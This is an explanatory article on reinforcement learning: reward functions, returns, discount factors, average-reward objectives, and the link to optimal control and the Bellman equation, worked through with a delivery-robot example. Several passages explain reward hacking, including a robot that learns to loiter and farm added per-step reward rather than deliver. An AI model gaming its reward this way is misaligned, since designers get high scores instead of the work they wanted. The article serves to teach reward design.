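# Reward functions and returns: how designers tell a reinforcement learning agent what to do

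## What are a reward function and a return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, from numerical scores rather than examples of correct answers. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of the agent's activity, instead of specifying which action to take in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the return, which is the total of these numbers over a whole run.

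The reward function expresses a human purpose in a form that a computer can optimise. It gets less attention than this role would suggest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that accounts of reinforcement learning often take the reward function as given, although in practice the correct one is rarely clear. They count four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to design a reward function when no measure of performance exists yet.

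### States, actions and the Markov decision process

The standard model divides time into steps. At step t the agent observes the state of the environment, s_t, and chooses an action, a_t. The environment then enters a new state, s_(t+1), the agent receives a reward, r_t, and the cycle repeats. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto stress how little the model assumes about steps, states and actions. A step need not last a fixed amount of time, and an action can be anything from setting the voltage on a motor to deciding to go to graduate school. States and actions can be as complex as the task requires, but the reward is always a single number. One of their examples is a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. Its state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, and its actions set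 a target temperature and a stirring rate. The reward might be the rate at which the vat is producing the chemical at that moment.

In a simpler example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel along an office corridor to a certain door. Each step earns −1, except the step that reaches the door, which earns +10 and ends the run. The robot can take a route of three steps or a route of five.

Mathematicians describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) build one from five components: a planning horizon (how long the decisions go on), a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the rewards, and the transition probabilities. A transition probability, written p(s′|s,a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. "Markov" means that rewards and transition probabilities depend on the past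 only through the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a low battery slows the robot down, the state has to include the battery level.

The agent's side of the process is its policy, π, the rule by which it chooses actions. A policy may be deterministic, or it may give each action a probability, π(a|s). When a policy runs in an environment it leaves behind a trajectory, τ, the sequence of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2 and so on. A trajectory with a beginning and an end, such as one delivery, is an episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product, which for fixed rewards comes to

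p(τ) = p_0(s_0) × π(a_0|s_0) × p(s_1|s_0,a_0) × π(a_1|s_1) × p(s_2|s_1,a_1) × …

where p_0 is the distribution of starting states. The factors p belong to the world and the factors π belong to the agent, so training can change which trajectories are likely only by changing π. Suppose the robot always starts in the same place, moves without error, and picks the short route three times out of four. Then the three-step trajectory has probability 0.75 and the five-step trajectory 0.25.

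Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Who can alter the reward therefore matters much more than where it is physically computed. The agent may know the reward formula and still find the task hard, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

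### What the reward may depend on

Authors write the reward function in one of three ways. R(s) gives a reward for being in a state, R(s,a) for taking an action in a state, and R(s,a,s′) for a transition from a state through an action to the next state. All three are Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) allows any of them and excludes only rewards that depend on earlier history.

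The delivery robot's reward fits R(s,a,s′) most naturally, since the +10 depends on where the step ends. On a dry floor R(s,a) would do equally well, because the state and the action together fix the next state. Now let the floor by the door be wet, so that a step towards the door succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The transition form keeps its two numbers, +10 for arriving and −1 for slipping. R(s,a) has room for only one, and the usual choice is their average, weighted by the transition probabilities:

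R(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8

Puterman and Chan allow this substitution under any criterion that rests on expected reward. Such criteria cover most of reinforcement learning, which is why so many textbooks write R(s,a) without comment. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) adds that a designer may move reward between the possible next states without changing the best policies for that task, as long as the average stays the same. The robot's designer could give a reward of 9.75 for arriving and nothing for slipping, which also averages 7.8.

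But the average loses information that a designer sometimes needs. *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some criteria of optimality require the form with the next state. For instance, a designer who worries about bad outcomes cannot tell from the average whether the step earns 7.8 for certain or could earn either +10 or −1. The average also depends on the floor being wet. Once the floor dries, 7.8 is wrong but +10 and −1 are still right, so the longer form is safer for a reward function that will be moved from one building to another, or from a simulator to a building. Designers may also add shaping rewards, which guide learning but are not part of the goal. The best-known safe way of adding them works only on rewards that take the next state as an input, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains.

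R(s), the most restrictive form, cannot give different rewards for different actions in the same state. Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot arm that picks up and places objects might receive +1 per object and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. R(s) can include that penalty only if the state records the jerkiness. The form suits tasks in which only reaching a goal matters. Murphy gives the example of a goal-conditioned process, where the reward is 1 if the current state is the goal and 0 otherwise. The delivery robot's rewards also fit this form if the designer bases each one on the square the robot has just entered.

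The notation r(s) in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can be misleading because it stands for an average reward over the policy's own actions as well as over next states. This average changes with the policy, even if the designer has not changed the task.

### From rewards to a return

A trajectory produces a list of rewards, and the designer needs some way to say that one list is better than another. The return does this by collapsing the list into a single number. Counted from step t onward, it is

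G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay; how to choose it is a design question of its own. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The return of the whole trajectory, G(τ), is the return counted from the first step, G_0. (Sutton and Barto number the same rewards from t + 1 instead of t. Both conventions are common, and the difference is one of labelling only.)

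For the delivery robot the two routes come out as follows.

| Route | Rewards | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | −1, −1, +10 | 8 | −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 |
| Five steps | −1, −1, −1, −1, +10 | 6 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 6.561 ≈ 3.12 |

The short route has the higher return with or without discounting, because the long route includes two extra penalties. Discounting widens the gap because the +10 comes later on the long route.

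Each return contains the next one. Take r_t out of the sum, and what remains is γ times the return from the following step:

G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1)

with the return after the end of an episode set to zero. This makes returns easy to compute backwards. At the last step the robot's return is 10. One step earlier it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and one step before that −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is the return of the short route. The long route passes through the same figures and carries on: −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, then −1 + 0.9 × 4.58 ≈ 3.12. A robot three steps from the door has a return of 6.2 ahead of it, however it got there. Many learning algorithms exploit exactly this. They do not have to wait for the end of an episode to learn from a step, since one observed reward plus an estimate of everything after it is already an estimate of the return.

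Rewards can also be averaged instead of summed. *Objectives*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), defines an average return per step. It suits systems such as an internet switch, which may take a hundred million actions a second and runs with no natural end.

### Why one reward says little about one step

The robot's first step earns −1 on both routes, so only the later rewards make one route better than the other. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. That is a fair description of a single moment, but the current reward alone would be a poor guide to action because the agent's goal is to maximize the accumulated reward.

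Sometimes the action with the highest immediate reward is the wrong one. Van Roy describes a vendor who sells concert tickets at a standard price and a higher VIP price, and who must decide at each moment whether to accept a request for a standard ticket. If the reward is the expected revenue of the next time step, accepting always earns at least as much reward as refusing. Suppose one ticket is left, a standard buyer offers 50 for it, and there is a one-half probability that a VIP buyer who would pay 200 will arrive later. Refusing earns nothing now but 100 on average later, so a vendor who considered only the immediate reward would make the mistake of selling for 50.

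To judge a step, then, one needs an estimate of the return that follows it. The value of a state under a policy, V_π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy:

V_π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

Q_π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. For the robot that picks the short route three times out of four, with γ = 1, the starting position has a value V of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. The first step of the short route has a Q of 8, and the first step of the long route has a Q of 6. Q minus V is called the advantage, which is +0.5 for the short route and −1.5 for the long one. The advantage therefore distinguishes the two first steps even though both earn a reward of −1.

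A state's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that wanders at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from a square called A earns +10 and takes the agent to a square near the bottom edge, while any move from a square called B earns +5 and takes it to a square where it is less likely to hit the edge. The value of A is 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent is likely to hit the edge from where it lands. The landing square has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Values follow the same recursion as returns, which in this form is called the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it.

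### What training maximises

Returns allow a designer to compare trajectories, but what training has to choose is a policy, and one policy can produce many trajectories. As Van Roy puts the point, the rewards arrive only after the choice of policy, so the choice has to rest on expectations. The training objective is therefore the expected return,

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

averaged over all the trajectories that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher J. The robot that takes the short route three times out of four scores J = 7.5, and one that always takes it scores 8, which is the most this corridor allows.

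Nobody can observe J directly, but an engineer can observe finished trajectories. Knox and colleagues note that the mean return of a sample of trajectories is an unbiased estimate of J. If the robot makes 100 deliveries and happens to take the short route on 77 of them, the estimate is 7.54 instead of the true value of 7.5. Knox and colleagues also say that, roughly speaking, many learning algorithms alternate between estimating J for one or more policies from experience and using the estimates to pick a better policy.

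Several other fields work with the same quantities under different names. The following table adapts the one that Knox and colleagues give.

| Field | Score of a whole trajectory, G(τ) | Score of one step, R |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Motion planning | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
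| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no common name |
| Utility theory | utility | no common name |
| Optimisation | objective, to maximise or minimise | no common name |

Some of these matches are loose. Fitness normally describes a policy rather than a single trajectory, and may be the average over however many runs the experimenter made. "Objective" often means J together with the instruction to maximise or minimise it. Control engineers minimise costs rather than maximise rewards. In Murphy's glossary, they call the agent the controller and the environment the plant.

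### The reward and the task metric

The office that buys the delivery robot might judge a finished delivery by whether the parcel arrived undamaged within two minutes and without a collision. A measure that people use to judge a finished trajectory is called the task metric. The designer may or may not train the agent on it. The robot's reward depends only on steps and the door, so it leaves out damage and collisions. If the short route runs through a crowd and the long one is empty, the short route still has the higher return, 8 versus 6, but the office would prefer the long one. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high return through behaviour that the designer did not want.

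Even careful designers can struggle to close the gap, because a realistic metric has many parts. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and then combine them into one number. Different combinations generally rank policies differently, and a perfect optimiser will pursue whichever one it is given. Knox and colleagues advise that, where possible, the return from the true reward (the reward before any shaping) should agree with the main metric people will use to evaluate the trained policy.

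Designers who have settled on a metric can still choose among reward functions. For the video game Tetris, Van Roy offers two natural candidates. One rewards each action with the number of rows it clears, and the other gives a very large penalty for the action that ends the game and zero for every other action. Both describe good play, but they differ greatly in how often the agent receives a nonzero reward.

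A reward is sparse if it is zero on almost every step, and dense if it gives the agent information on most steps. Chess has a sparse reward if the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. Van Roy's formulation of mathematics for a language model also has a sparse reward. Each action adds one token (a fragment of text), and the reward is zero until the model ends its message with a solution that a checker can verify. A walking robot that earns reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion has a dense reward. With a sparse reward, as Murphy notes, the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach a goal it does not know, so learning may hardly begin even when the reward function is entirely correct.

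The delivery robot's reward falls between sparse and dense. It is never zero, but the −1 is the same whether the robot moves towards the door or away from it, so until the robot first reaches the door, it learns that each step lowers its return but not which way to go. A properly dense version might reward the robot for each metre it gets closer to the door. This would speed up learning, but it assumes that getting closer is always progress, which is false in any building where the route to the door starts in the opposite direction.

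Sparse and dense rewards can still encourage the same behaviour. Sutton and Barto show this with a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give +1 for every step without a fall, so the return is the number of steps the pole stays up. Or the designer can give −1 for a fall and zero otherwise, with γ below 1, so each further step of balance delays the penalty and shrinks its contribution to the return. In both cases, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

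One of their exercises shows why the second version needs discounting. A robot in a maze earns +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and the designer uses the plain sum of rewards as the return. After a while, the robot shows no improvement. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. The delivery robot would have the same problem without its −1 per step. With +10 at the door and zero elsewhere, both routes have a return of 10. Setting γ to 0.9 restores the difference, giving 8.1 for the short route and 6.56 for the long one.

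## How do horizon and discount change the task?

Discounting gave the maze robot an incentive to hurry, even though its rewards stayed the same. So besides the rewards, the designer has to decide how many steps count towards the return and how much weight each one gets, since both choices can change which policy is best.

### Three objectives

The finite-horizon objective is a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, T:

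r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)

A plain sum of rewards over a fixed horizon suits tasks with a deadline, where the best action depends on the time left. A ticket vendor may be right to refuse 50 for the last ticket a week before the concert but to accept it in the last minute, so Van Roy makes the remaining time part of the state. Episodic tasks such as parcel delivery use the same sum, but the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts.

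Plain sums fail when a task has no end. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. The discounted objective can, because with γ below 1 the total stays finite. The average-reward objective divides the plain sum by the number of steps:

(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)) / T, as T grows without limit

Discounting suits tasks in which earlier reward really is better, or which might stop at any moment. Averaging suits systems like the internet switch, where Van Roy argues that any sensible γ would be extremely close to 1. Since there is no obvious value to choose, the designer may as well let γ approach 1, in which case the discounted return multiplied by 1−γ approaches the average reward.

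The two objectives can have different optimal policies. Suppose a factory can skip its maintenance, which earns 10 today and 1 on every later day, or carry it out, which earns nothing today and 2 on every later day. Maintenance has the higher average, 2 against 1, but with γ = 0.9, skipping it has the higher discounted return, 19 against 18. Maintenance has the higher discounted return only when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold of this kind, though the designer rarely knows where it lies. Some policy is optimal for every γ between the threshold and 1, and such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes the common practice of pushing γ towards 1 to approximate a Blackwell-optimal policy.

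Average reward also has a weakness, because it is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Every game of Tetris that ends has an average of zero, however many rows the player cleared. Van Roy breaks such ties with the relative return, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below the long-run average. For a game that ends, that average is zero, so the relative return is the total score.

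### What γ stands for

The discount factor has a purely mathematical use in keeping returns finite. If no reward is larger than 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the limit is 100, so the designer can compare policies by their returns.

Discounting can also express a preference for early reward. An investor may enjoy spending money this year more than next year, and an office may want its parcels soon. In Murphy's example, an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 gets a discounted return of 0.86 if it takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so it has a mild incentive to hurry.

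A third reading treats γ as a fact about the world. Suppose that after each step the process ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, and otherwise goes on. The agent collects r_0 for certain. It collects r_1 only if the process survives one chance of ending, which has probability γ, and r_2 only if the process survives two, which has probability γ². The expected plain sum of rewards is then

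r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

which is exactly the discounted return. The expected number of steps is 1/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's short route had a discounted return of 6.2. The expected return is the same without discounting if the robot breaks down with probability 0.1 after each step. The robot then has a 0.1 probability of stopping after one step with a total reward of −1, a 0.09 probability of stopping after two steps with a total of −2, and a 0.81 probability of reaching the door with a total of 8. Its expected total is −0.1 − 0.18 + 6.48 = 6.2.

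If γ is interpreted as the probability that the task continues after each step, the designer can estimate it from data. A robot that fails on average once in 200 steps suggests γ = 0.995. But this interpretation assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step and that the agent can't influence it. If the robot breaks down more often on the stairs, that risk belongs in the transition probabilities, so that the agent can learn to avoid it.

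### Patience and reversed choices

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 3γ^10 now. With γ = 0.95 that is 1.80, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.85 it is 0.59, so the agent should take the 1. The choice flips at a γ of about 0.896, where 3γ^10 = 1. Both values of γ look reasonable, and the designer couldn't tell from the reward function alone that they lead to opposite behaviour.

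The general rule in *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. The paper applies this rule to biology and economics as well as machine learning. A reward that triples in ten steps grows at ln 3 / 10, about 0.110 per step. The discount rate is −ln γ, so the agent should wait when γ is 0.95 (a rate of 0.051) but not when γ is 0.85 (a rate of 0.163). Only the difference between the two rates matters, so an observer who sees an agent refuse to wait cannot tell whether it discounts steeply or expects the reward to grow slowly.

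The discount factor γ also affects how much an agent should explore. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a gambler with two slot machines. In one version of their example, the safe machine pays 0.5 per pull, while the risky one has a 0.2 chance of being a machine that always pays 1 and otherwise always pays nothing. A single pull of the risky machine reveals which kind it is. That pull earns 0.2 on average, 0.3 less than the safe machine pays. But it also gives the gambler a 0.2 chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later pull, an expected gain of 0.1 per pull. The discounted sum of those gains is 0.1 × γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 0.3 only if γ is above 0.75. An agent with a lower γ does better to stay with the safe machine, so it never learns whether the risky one is better.

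Raising γ can switch an agent's choice and then switch it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. Above it, the agent goes left again because the later loss cancels too much of the 50.

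### The length of a step

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is often called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, so a robot that acts 50 times a second looks about 2 seconds ahead, while one that acts 10 times a second looks about 10 seconds ahead. Slowing the control loop to save computing power therefore changes the task, even if the reward function and γ stay the same.

To keep the task the same, the engineer has to hold the discount per second constant. One step at 10 per second lasts as long as five steps at 50 per second, so the new factor should be 0.99^5, or about 0.951. Rewards that accrue with time must also be held constant per second. A penalty of −1 per step adds up to −50 per second at the faster rate but only −10 at the slower one.

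Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, about 37% of the return comes from steps after the hundredth. The return is also very sensitive to γ when γ is near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of reward by more than 10%.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

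A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing the task. If all the delivery robot's rewards double, every return doubles, and the same policy still has the highest expected return. In practice, however, very large or very small rewards can cause problems for a learning algorithm.

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the ranking of policies when all trajectories have the same length, because every policy's score shifts by the same amount. Over T steps, the plain sum of rewards rises by cT. In a task that never ends, the discounted return rises by c/(1−γ) and the average reward by c.

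It does change when episodes vary in length. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants to avoid negative rewards and adds 2 to the reward at each step, so that −1 becomes +1 and +10 becomes +12. Episodes stop after 100 steps if the robot has not arrived. With γ = 1, the short route now earns 1 + 1 + 12 = 14, while avoiding the door for the whole episode earns 100. A robot that can observe the time step can earn 111 by avoiding the door for 99 steps and entering on the last one. Before the change, avoiding the door for the whole episode would have earned −100.

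Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. If the designer subtracts 2 from each reward in the pole-balancing task, the agent receives −1 per step instead of +1, so the best policy is to drop the pole immediately.

When an episode ends, the agent formally moves into a state where it stays forever and earns zero. The robot's designer added 2 to every step before the end but nothing to the steps after it. This changed the ranking because ending early gave up the added reward. If the designer also added 2 to each remaining step up to the hundredth, every trajectory would gain exactly 200. The short route would then earn 208 and avoiding the door would earn 100, which would restore the original ranking.

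Discounting can hide the mistake. With γ = 0.9, loitering under the altered rewards is worth about 10 and the short route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 12 = 11.62, so the robot still delivers. With γ = 0.99, loitering is worth about 63 and the short route less than 14, so the robot loiters. If a designer tested the reward at γ = 0.9 and later raised γ to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead, it would stop delivering parcels.

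Time limits need similar care. An episode may stop because the task is over or because the experimenter wanted to start again. If a walking robot's training runs stop after 1,000 steps for convenience, the robot would have kept earning reward, so an algorithm that records the final state as worth nothing underestimates its value.

### The discount in the task and the discount in training

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that γ would ideally come from the task, because its value is part of the objective. The thesis also reports that with neural networks, a γ below 1 generally gives much steadier performance, even when the objective has no discounting. Many researchers therefore train on a discounted return and then judge the result by total or average reward. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective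 a "crutch" for this reason.

A low γ speeds up the calculation of values. Many algorithms start from a guess and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to it. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Mathematicians call this property contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the source of strong convergence guarantees. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 22 passes with γ = 0.9 and about 230 with γ = 0.99.

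Samiei and colleagues measured how much the best training discount can differ from the task's discount. They trained simple agents in small grid worlds with ten values of γ, from 0.5 to 1, and scored them by undiscounted return, which corresponds to γ = 1. Yet agents that gathered 40 scattered items did best with effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps. In a world of four rooms, where a large prize disappeared after 2,116 steps, the best horizon was 128 steps. Spreading the items out or reducing their number favoured longer horizons.

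They also tried to automate the choice of γ. Their agent learns a separate set of action values for each γ, and a small network sets the weight of each set in each state. Across a sequence of three tasks, the agent did nearly as well as with the best single γ. In about half of the runs on the last task, the network put most weight on discount factors that do worse on their own, yet the agent still collected the large prize every time. The method has so far been tested only on small grids with ten random seeds, so it is promising but does not yet replace tuning.

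Other recent results give no simple rule for choosing the discount factor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm as it runs, larger discount factors (γ) helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a higher γ gave steadier convergence when noise was high, but favored a lower γ when noise was low. It attributes the high-noise result to distant rewards helping to outweigh noisy immediate feedback.

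The training discount can steer an agent away from the behaviour the designer wanted. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trained an agent to write formulas that predict stock returns, one symbol at a time. With γ below 1, the reward for a long formula comes later and is discounted more, which pushes the agent towards short formulas whether or not they predict better. Of the five values tested, from 0.5 to 1, γ = 1 gave the best results. Designers can guard against this problem by tuning the training discount like any other parameter and choosing the value by the return that the task itself calls for.

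For continuing tasks there is a further argument that the discount may not belong in the objective at all. A learner with limited capacity cannot do its best in every state, so it needs some way to weigh one state against another. Suppose it weighs each state by how often its policy visits that state in the long run. Averaging the Bellman equation over those visits gives

average value = average reward + γ × average value

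so the average value equals the average reward divided by 1−γ. Every γ then ranks the policies in the same order as average reward does. Discounting makes a difference only if the designer weighs states in some other way, for example by where the process starts.

### Does the discount have to be constant?

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat γ as a setting, whereas economists treat it as a fact about a person's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the economists' justification to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a constant discount factor from two conditions, stationarity and impatience. Stationarity means that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Impatience means that an earlier reward is better than an equal later one.

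The core argument assumes that people value a stream of rewards as a weighted sum, where a reward k steps away has weight D(k) and D(0) = 1. Under stationarity, delaying two options by the same amount cannot change the choice between them, so the ratio D(k+1)/D(k) must equal the same constant γ for every k. Then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ², and in general D(k) = γ^k, which is exponential discounting. Impatience makes γ less than 1.

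People often violate stationarity. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes the typical case, in which someone prefers a smaller reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but prefers the larger one when the same choice lies 365 and 366 days away. A hyperbolic discount, 1/(1 + kt) for a delay t, fits this pattern. With k = 0.2 per day, a reward of 110 tomorrow is worth 91.7 today, so the person takes 100 today instead. When the rewards are 365 and 366 days away, the 100 is worth 1.35 and the 110 is worth 1.48, so the person plans to wait for the 110. If the person restarts the discount curve each day, they will abandon that plan on day 365 and take the 100.

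Hyperbolic discounting can nevertheless be reasonable when the chance of losing the reward is constant but unknown. Suppose a process is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 0.5 chance of surviving each step, or safe, with a 0.99 chance. Its chance of surviving the first step is 0.745. If it is still running after ten steps, it is almost certainly safe, and its chance of surviving the next step is about 0.989. The discount becomes milder as evidence of safety builds up. Averaging over a suitable gamma distribution of risks gives an exact hyperbola.

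An agent that reasons in this way keeps to its plans, because it remembers how long it has already survived and does not restart the discount curve. The drawback, as Schultheis and colleagues show, is that its best policy depends on the time elapsed as well as the state. They also prove that some hyperbolic discounts, including the familiar form 1/(1 + kt), fail to keep the return finite. Under that form, a steady reward of 1 per step still adds up to infinity.

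Pitis also questions the constant discount. He asks which preferences a rational agent could have over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and finds some that no fixed γ can represent. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down a level at any time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100, and Pitis assigns values to several plans that involve jumping too.

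With a fixed γ, the values of jumping at once and jumping one step later determine the value of staying on a path forever. Suppose γ is 0.9, and that from the middle path jumping at once is worth 80 and jumping one step later is worth 70. The reward for the extra step must then be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the middle path forever must be worth −2/(1−0.9) = −20. With the same γ, Pitis's values give −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one, although the agent prefers the high path. He proves that the calculated values reverse the agent's preference for every γ from 0 up to 1, as long as the model has just one state for each path.

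He then derives what rationality does require from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, under which two utility functions describe the same preferences only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The key addition is dynamic consistency: the agent ranks future policies in the same way just before an action and just after it. Its utilities before and after must therefore be related by a multiple and a constant,

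U(before) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × expected U(after)

where the constant R acts as the reward and the multiple Γ acts as the discount. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same for every state and action. It may even exceed 1 in places, provided that the agent discounts in the long run.

This does less damage in ordinary practice than it may seem to, because Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ there is a reward function whose optimal policy and optimal values match the agent's true preferences. However, the fixed-γ model may still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. A designer who expects training to find the best policy can ignore this problem. But training on a hard task usually ends with a suboptimal policy, so the designer cannot be sure that a higher return means a better policy.

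## Is maximising reward the same as minimising a control cost?

Engineers who design autopilots, power grids and chemical plants also choose actions by adding up a score over a trajectory. Their field is optimal control, and their score is a penalty. At each step the engineer charges a stage cost, c(s,a), for instance for drifting off course or burning fuel, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. A change of sign turns this into reinforcement learning:

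r(s,a) = −c(s,a)

Every return is then the negative of a total cost, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one with the lowest expected cost. The value of a state is the negative of its cost-to-go, C_π(s), which is the expected cost from that state onward:

V_π(s) = −C_π(s)

Switching from reward to cost changes very little for the delivery robot. Its undiscounted returns of 8 and 6 equal 11 minus the number of steps. A control engineer could instead assign a cost of 1 to each step, with nothing extra at the door, and would rank the two routes in the same order. The cost-to-go from any square would be the number of steps left.

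Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) state this identity in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for both fields. They conclude that many differences between the fields come from assumptions and priorities rather than from different problems. The shared mathematics supports this conclusion, but different priorities can still lead to controllers that behave in opposite ways.

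### Bellman's equation

Both fields are based on dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in a 1957 book. Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself while the machine runs, emerged in the 1960s from work on aircraft and industrial plants. Reinforcement learning developed from the 1980s, when researchers connected a learning rule inspired by dopamine signals in the brain to adaptive control and approximate dynamic programming.

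Dynamic programming works backwards from the end. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (Buchli, Farshidian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small map of one-way roads, each with a cost, and ten possible paths from start to finish. Adding up costs from the start finds the lowest-cost path, but a traveller who strays from it has to begin the calculation again. Working back from the finish gives the lowest cost of reaching it from every point, called the cost-to-go. From any point, the traveller can then take the road with the lowest sum of its own cost and the cost-to-go at its far end. In this example the two calculations take about the same effort, 28 units against 30.

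The method relies on the fact that, from any point on an optimal path, the rest of the path is also optimal. Bellman called this the principle of optimality. If a lower-cost ending existed, the traveller could switch to it and reduce the cost of the whole path.

The same principle turns the recursion of the return, G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1), into an equation for the best policy. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. Its expected return is the expected reward of that action plus γ times the optimal value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states:

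Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)

The agent cannot do better than to take the action with the highest Q*, so

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The Bellman equation of the first section holds for any policy, good or bad, while this one holds only for the optimal values. The control engineer's version has a minimum in place of the maximum:

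C*(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) C*(s′)]

The equation saves a great deal of computation. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences of actions to compare, and each extra step doubles that number. Buchli and colleagues point out that a backward pass chooses one action at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The number of states is a harder problem. If an engineer divides each state variable into ten levels, six variables give a million states and twelve give a trillion. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and it is why both fields mostly use approximations.

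### The equation in continuous time

Aircraft and chemical plants change continuously, so control engineers often model them in continuous time instead of discrete steps. They write x for the state and u for the action, and describe how the state changes with dx/dt = f(x,u). The cost consists of a running cost L(x,u), which accrues per unit of time, and a terminal cost Φ(x), which applies once, at the end time T. For a drone that has to land on a pad, the running cost might be battery power and the terminal cost the distance from the pad at touchdown. The chess reward of +1 or −1 at the end of a game has only a terminal part.

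The Bellman equation carries over if one takes a very short step of length δ. The cost-to-go now depends on the time t as well as the state, and without discounting it satisfies

C*(t,x) = min over u of [L(x,u)δ + C*(t+δ, x+f(x,u)δ)]

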